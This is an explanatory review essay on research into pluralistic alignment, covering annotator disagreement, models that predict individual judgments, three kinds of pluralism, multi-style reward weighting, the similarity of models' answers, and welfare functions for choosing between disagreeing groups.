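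Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that imputation helped because these annotators had far fewer than 30 labels of their own, so imputation let the prompt include more examples. But the extra examples may have given ChatGPT information about how the scale worked and which answers were common, and little about the person. If they had provided much information about the person, adding the person's real labels should have helped further, but it made the predictions worse on most datasets.

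Lowmanstone and colleagues warn that a system that predicts individuals' judgments well may do so by copying parts of their identity, which those people could see as a misuse of their data or a violation of their privacy. They ask developers to get consent before applying such models. They also worry that synthetic opinions will discourage practitioners from consulting real people, which would weaken the data and reduce the participation of the people it is supposed to represent. The proposal to use fewer annotators where a model predicts agreement carries the same risk, because it replaces some people's answers with a prediction that they would have agreed.

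### Turning votes into comparisons

Kang also lists *Prefer to Classify* (Kim, Shin and Kang, 2023) among his methods for individual preferences, but the paper uses disagreement to train a better classifier for everyone.

Suppose nine of ten annotators call one review positive and six of ten call another positive. Both get the majority label "positive", but the votes suggest that the first is a clearer case. Kim and colleagues use this difference to form a pair in which the first review is "preferred" as an example of positive sentiment, not as a matter of anyone's taste.

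The model gives each text in a pair a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the first text is preferred is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to match the preferences in the pairs, while the same model learns to predict the ordinary labels. A further rule pushes the model to be more confident about the label of the preferred text.

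On six datasets with voting records, this method raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points over ordinary training. It also beat every other method Kim and colleagues tried for using annotators' votes, including training directly on soft labels. On one set of reviews, its predicted probabilities were the closest to the real split of votes, so it was also better at estimating how people divide.

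Vote shares are an imperfect substitute for asking people to compare texts, because they show how many people found a text positive but not how positive they found it. Kim and colleagues also paid crowd workers to say which of two texts was more positive, neutral or negative, and collected 5,000 comparisons. In one pair, the votes favored a review about getting three vegetables and fries for just over $11, but the workers chose a review praising someone who listened to the customer's ideas and gave excellent advice.

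The workers' comparisons helped most on reviews that annotators disagreed about. Kim and colleagues added either 5,000 more labeled reviews or the 5,000 comparisons to a set of 7,500 labeled reviews. Overall accuracy was similar, at 71.2 percent with the extra labels and 71.7 percent with the comparisons. On the reviews with the most disagreement, accuracy was 57.9 percent with the extra labels and 62.1 percent with the comparisons.

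This is good evidence that disagreement contains information worth keeping. But the training pairs do not record who cast each vote. If the nine people who liked a review and the one who disliked it had all voted the other way on a second review, the model would learn both vote shares but not that the same person was in the minority each time. A developer could use the model to predict that a joke will divide its readers, but the prediction would be the same for every reader.

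## Representing many opinions and values in one model

Collecting judgments from many people is slow and expensive, and Kang hoped that language models could supply some of the variety. In the April 2024 slides where he called disagreement "essential to inclusive AI", he also described language models as a "compressed database of diverse opinions", because they learn from text by many people. He added that researchers still needed to "calibrate accurate spectrums" of opinion. Calibration matters because a language model, unlike a database, can produce an opinion that nobody holds, or repeat one common opinion and leave out the rest.

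### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent disagreement. Suppose 70 percent of people in a town think it is fine to leave a wedding early and 30 percent think it is rude.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would explain both views. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

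A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given. For example, if a user's family expects guests to stay until the end, the model could give advice that fits that family.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people ask about the wedding, about 70 hear that leaving is fine and about 30 hear that it is rude. An Overton-pluralistic model would give all 100 the same two-sided answer, so one model may be unable to satisfy both definitions.

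Kang's group has worked on all three kinds, though the work fits the definitions only loosely. Predicting how annotators' votes will split is closest to distributional pluralism, and predicting one annotator's labels could help steer a model toward that person. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Kang's group that Sorensen and colleagues cite for Overton pluralism. The group also trained models to write in chosen combinations of styles, which resembles steering, but it trained a separate model for each combination, and the definition requires one model that takes the perspective as an input.

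### Asking a model for more opinions

Hayati and colleagues gave models a statement and asked for as many agreeing and disagreeing opinions as possible. For each opinion, the model also had to explain its reasons and name its criteria, which are words or short phrases for the values behind the opinion. Having to name a new value is meant to make the model less likely to reword its last opinion.

GPT-4 gave reasons both to agree and to disagree with the statement "It's good to be a hard worker". It agreed because hard work brings productivity and success, self-esteem, and resilience, and disagreed because hard work can cause burnout, reduce time with family, and disturb a person's peace of mind. A human writer also mentioned burnout, but added that working smart can be more effective and that the value of hard work depends on the context.

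Counting criteria can make a narrow set of arguments look broad. All three of GPT-4's objections concern the worker's well-being, but only one of the person's three does. GPT-4 still attached nine criteria to its objections, including leisure, family and health. Hayati and colleagues merge criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", before they count them, but leisure, family and health would probably remain separate.

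Their first measure of variety was the average distance between the embeddings of a model's reasons. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a higher score means more variety. In the first three rows of the table, the prompt included a sample answer with ten opinions.

| Model | Social norms: no criteria | Social norms: criteria | Debates: no criteria | Debates: criteria |
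|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4, no sample answer | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Asking for criteria helped the weaker models most and made little difference to GPT-4. When the prompt had no sample answer, asking for criteria made GPT-4's answers less varied, perhaps because the request confused it. Five sample answers also produced less variety than one, since the models followed the samples more closely.

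To find out how many different opinions a model could produce, Hayati and colleagues asked for one opinion, fed it back and requested more, in steps of three, up to 20. The model typically reached seven or eight groups of criteria for each side on social norms and debates, four or five when it argued over whether a post was hate speech, and 20 when it continued a story. Hayati and colleagues interpret this as a saturation point that depends on how subjective the task is. They acknowledge that the number of criteria groups may not appear to level off by 20 opinions, and expect longer lists of stories to bring more criteria. The experiment shows that some tasks produce more variety than others, but it stops too early to establish a maximum.

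They also paid crowd workers to write opinions on some of the same statements. On social norms, people produced an average of 9.17 groups of criteria for agreement and GPT-4 produced 8.14. For disagreement, the averages were 10.04 and 7.91. One person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, while two people together matched or exceeded it. The averages for people therefore seem to combine several writers.

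The comparison may underestimate people, because GPT-4 extracted the criteria from their opinions and could have missed unfamiliar ideas. The writers were also mostly white and most often had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, so a broader group might have produced more ideas. When disagreeing with a social norm, the models most often cited freedom and autonomy, while the writers most often cited personal growth.

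Hayati and colleagues did not test whether the opinions match those of any real population, so their paper supports only the claim that a model can produce many opinions. Kang nevertheless cited it in March 2026 for work on aligning models' opinions with "survey-based distributions". Hayati and colleagues prompt the model for both sides even if 98 percent of people agree, and the output does not indicate which objections are common. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined Overton window can create this kind of false balance. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models at the time did this poorly.

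*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives without a special prompt. This would help users who don't think to ask for other views, but a developer would still have to decide which perspectives are reasonable.

### Combining several goals in training

Kang's method for combining values comes from work on writing style. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to write in two or three styles at once. The model completed four-word openings such as "One of the most", and a separate classifier for each style estimated how likely the text was to be in that style. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to increase its reward, a single number that combines the classifiers' scores.

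If the reward adds the scores, the model may learn the easier style well but the harder one poorly. Dynamic weighting gives more weight to the style the text lacks. Each weight comes from the gradient of the classifier's error, which measures how much the error would change if the classifier's output changed slightly. For a two-class classifier, the size of this gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the target style. Suppose a text should be informal and negative, and the classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9 to informality and 0.4 to negativity. The gradients are then in the ratio 0.1 to 0.6, so informality gets a weight of 0.14 and negativity gets 0.86.

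The paper defines the reward as the sum of *w*(1 − *p*) over the styles, where *w* is the style's weight if *p* is above 0.5 and minus that weight otherwise. The example text gets 0.14 × 0.1 − 0.86 × 0.6, or about −0.50, mostly as a penalty for not being negative enough.

As printed, the formula would reward the model more for barely reaching a style than for expressing it clearly. If the text's negativity rises to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.34, but if it rises to 0.9, the reward falls to 0.10. The paper also gives a second formula, which multiplies each classifier's score by its weight. With probabilities as the scores, that version gives the three texts rewards of 0.47, 0.66 and 0.90, which is the desired order. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code to see which formula produced the results.

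The table gives the percentage of texts in which the classifiers found both target styles. The middle column shows results for an older method that steers Llama 2 while it generates text, without retraining it.

| Target styles | Llama 2 | Steering without retraining | Dynamic weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and formal | 35.0 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Positive and informal | 23.9 | 27.8 | 46.0 |
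| Negative and formal | 7.0 | 7.6 | 37.5 |
| Negative and informal | 34.1 | 34.0 | 60.3 |

Training clearly helped with every combination, but the classifiers that graded the texts had also supplied the reward, so the model may partly have learned to write what those classifiers score highly. Dynamic weighting matters less than the table suggests. A much simpler reward, which gives each style +1 if it is present and −1 if not, produced both styles in 56.8 percent of the texts meant to be negative and informal, compared with 60.3 percent for dynamic weighting. On texts meant to be negative and formal, the simple reward was about 10 points better at formality, while dynamic weighting was about 8 points better at negativity. Human annotators preferred dynamic weighting to a reward based on the classifiers' raw scores, but de Langis and colleagues did not ask them to compare it with the simple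 reward.

The experiments cover only sentiment, formality, irony, emotion and toxicity. In his March 2026 statement, Kang cites the style paper for resolving conflicts between societal values with "crowdsourced resolution scenarios", which the experiments do not use. In 2024 he listed a separate method for steering several values as "in preparation", but in 2026 he was still citing the style paper for this part of his agenda.

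Styles can usually coexist. Few texts are both negative and formal, but a good letter of complaint is. Values such as freedom and security can require opposite actions, for example when someone asks a model how to pick a lock. A developer who applied dynamic weighting to these values would be training the model to favor whichever value it currently serves worst, which is a moral rule the developer would need to justify. The style training also changed some of the model's factual claims, a side effect that would be more serious if a developer trained a model on political values.

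### How varied models' answers are

A model may be able to produce many opinions and still give most users the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

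These scores exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers with different ideas also score about 0.7 if they respond to the same request. For example, a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief share a topic, length and tone. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

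It is also unclear whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the original models to a request for a metaphor about time, and 90 percent mentioned a river. But a river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

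Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality spread the embeddings out and made the most common idea less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. Hayati and colleagues' first measure relies on the same kind of distance between embeddings, so some of the gain they saw from naming criteria may likewise come from more varied wording. Their counts of criteria are better evidence of different opinions, though the counts have flaws too.

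Opinion surveys give stronger support to Kang's concern about averaging. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of models' answers and that of survey answers from several countries, with zero meaning the two were identical. Google's Gemma model was 0.36 from Americans' answers before developers trained it to follow instructions and please users, and 0.52 afterwards. Nearly all the models they tested moved further from people's answers after this kind of training.

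In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) explained that this training rewards a model for giving the highest-rated answer every time, even when many other answers are good. For example, models trained this way almost always pick 7 when asked for a random number. Sorensen also reported that the same training increases Overton pluralism. A developer can therefore make a model better at listing opinions while making it worse at reflecting how common they are.

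Instruction training can also make models harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use examples, such as a person's earlier survey answers, to predict the next one. Instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. It did not cause a similar drop on tests of general ability, so the models had not lost the general skill of learning from examples.

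As a remedy, they trained models on many sets of answers, each from one person or population, so that the models learned to adjust their predictions as they saw more of a set. The trained models usually adapted as well as the originals or better, and their answers were often closer to real distributions. The result supports Kang's view that data on human variation can make models more pluralistic. However, even the best model predicted a person's answers on a values survey correctly only 44 percent of the time. These were small open models, and someone would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

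### Choosing what to do when people disagree

Even a perfect representation of disagreement does not settle which view a system should act on. If 60 percent of users want a platform to remove a post and 40 percent want it to stay, the platform still has to either remove it or leave it up. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whom or what AI should align with.

Overton pluralism helps when a person makes the decision. A human moderator could read the best reasons on each side and reconsider, but an automated moderator would still need a rule for choosing. Under distributional pluralism, the rule would be to remove such posts 60 percent of the time, but then two people who wrote the same joke could be treated differently by chance. Always following the larger group would avoid this but would bring back the majority label that Kang wants to replace.

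Under steerable pluralism, whoever steers the model decides which values it follows. This works well for personal assistants, and Ziems and colleagues classify personalization as steerable pluralism. Kang's 2024 forecast that everyone would have a personal assistant at the level of GPT-4 has come only partly true. By late 2026, much stronger assistants were widely available, but far from everyone had one. An assistant can reasonably follow its user's values when it plans the user's dinner, but when a landlord's assistant writes to a tenant, the tenant has a stake in the result and no control over the assistant.

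It is also hard to check whether a model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's decision process. A model could therefore pass a test on past decisions but fail on a new case where the organization's values call for a different choice.

To make a collective choice, developers can score each option for every person affected and combine the scores with a welfare function. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe a family of these functions with a setting, α, for how much inequality matters. For *n* people with scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the group's score is

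((*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the score of the worst-off person. (At α = 1, the geometric mean is used instead.) Suppose removing a post scores 9, 9 and 1 for three people, while adding a warning label scores 5 for each. At α = 0, removal has the higher score, 6.3 to 5. At α = 2, the label does, 5 to about 2.5. The calculation makes the moral choice explicit, but someone still has to choose α, decide whose scores count and assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

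Researchers have discussed such rules at two workshops that Kang helped organize. The first took place on December 14, 2024, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and included a *Keynote Talk* by Melanie Mitchell. Kang writes that he founded this workshop, and NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists him among nine organizers. The second took place on July 11, 2026, at another conference, ICML, in Seoul. *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists Kang as one of nine organizers, along with Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, who led the studies of pluralism and uniform answers. The workshop's call for papers covered ways to reach consensus, democratic processes, and what to do when a system represents values that offend some cultural groups.

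Two papers from the first workshop offer different rules. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, 2024) addresses the difficulty of knowing how much each group cares about each criterion. Its method has a model generate several answers and picks the one with the highest score on its worst criterion. This protects people whose main concern would otherwise be outweighed, but a low score on one criterion can also rule out an answer that is much better on all the others.

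*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests that a system could reflect different people's values at different times. For example, an assistant that chooses music for a shared office could please each worker in turn. Taking turns is less useful when a decision is hard to reverse, such as whether to publish a private photograph, because people who disagreed with the decision may be unable to undo it when their turn comes.
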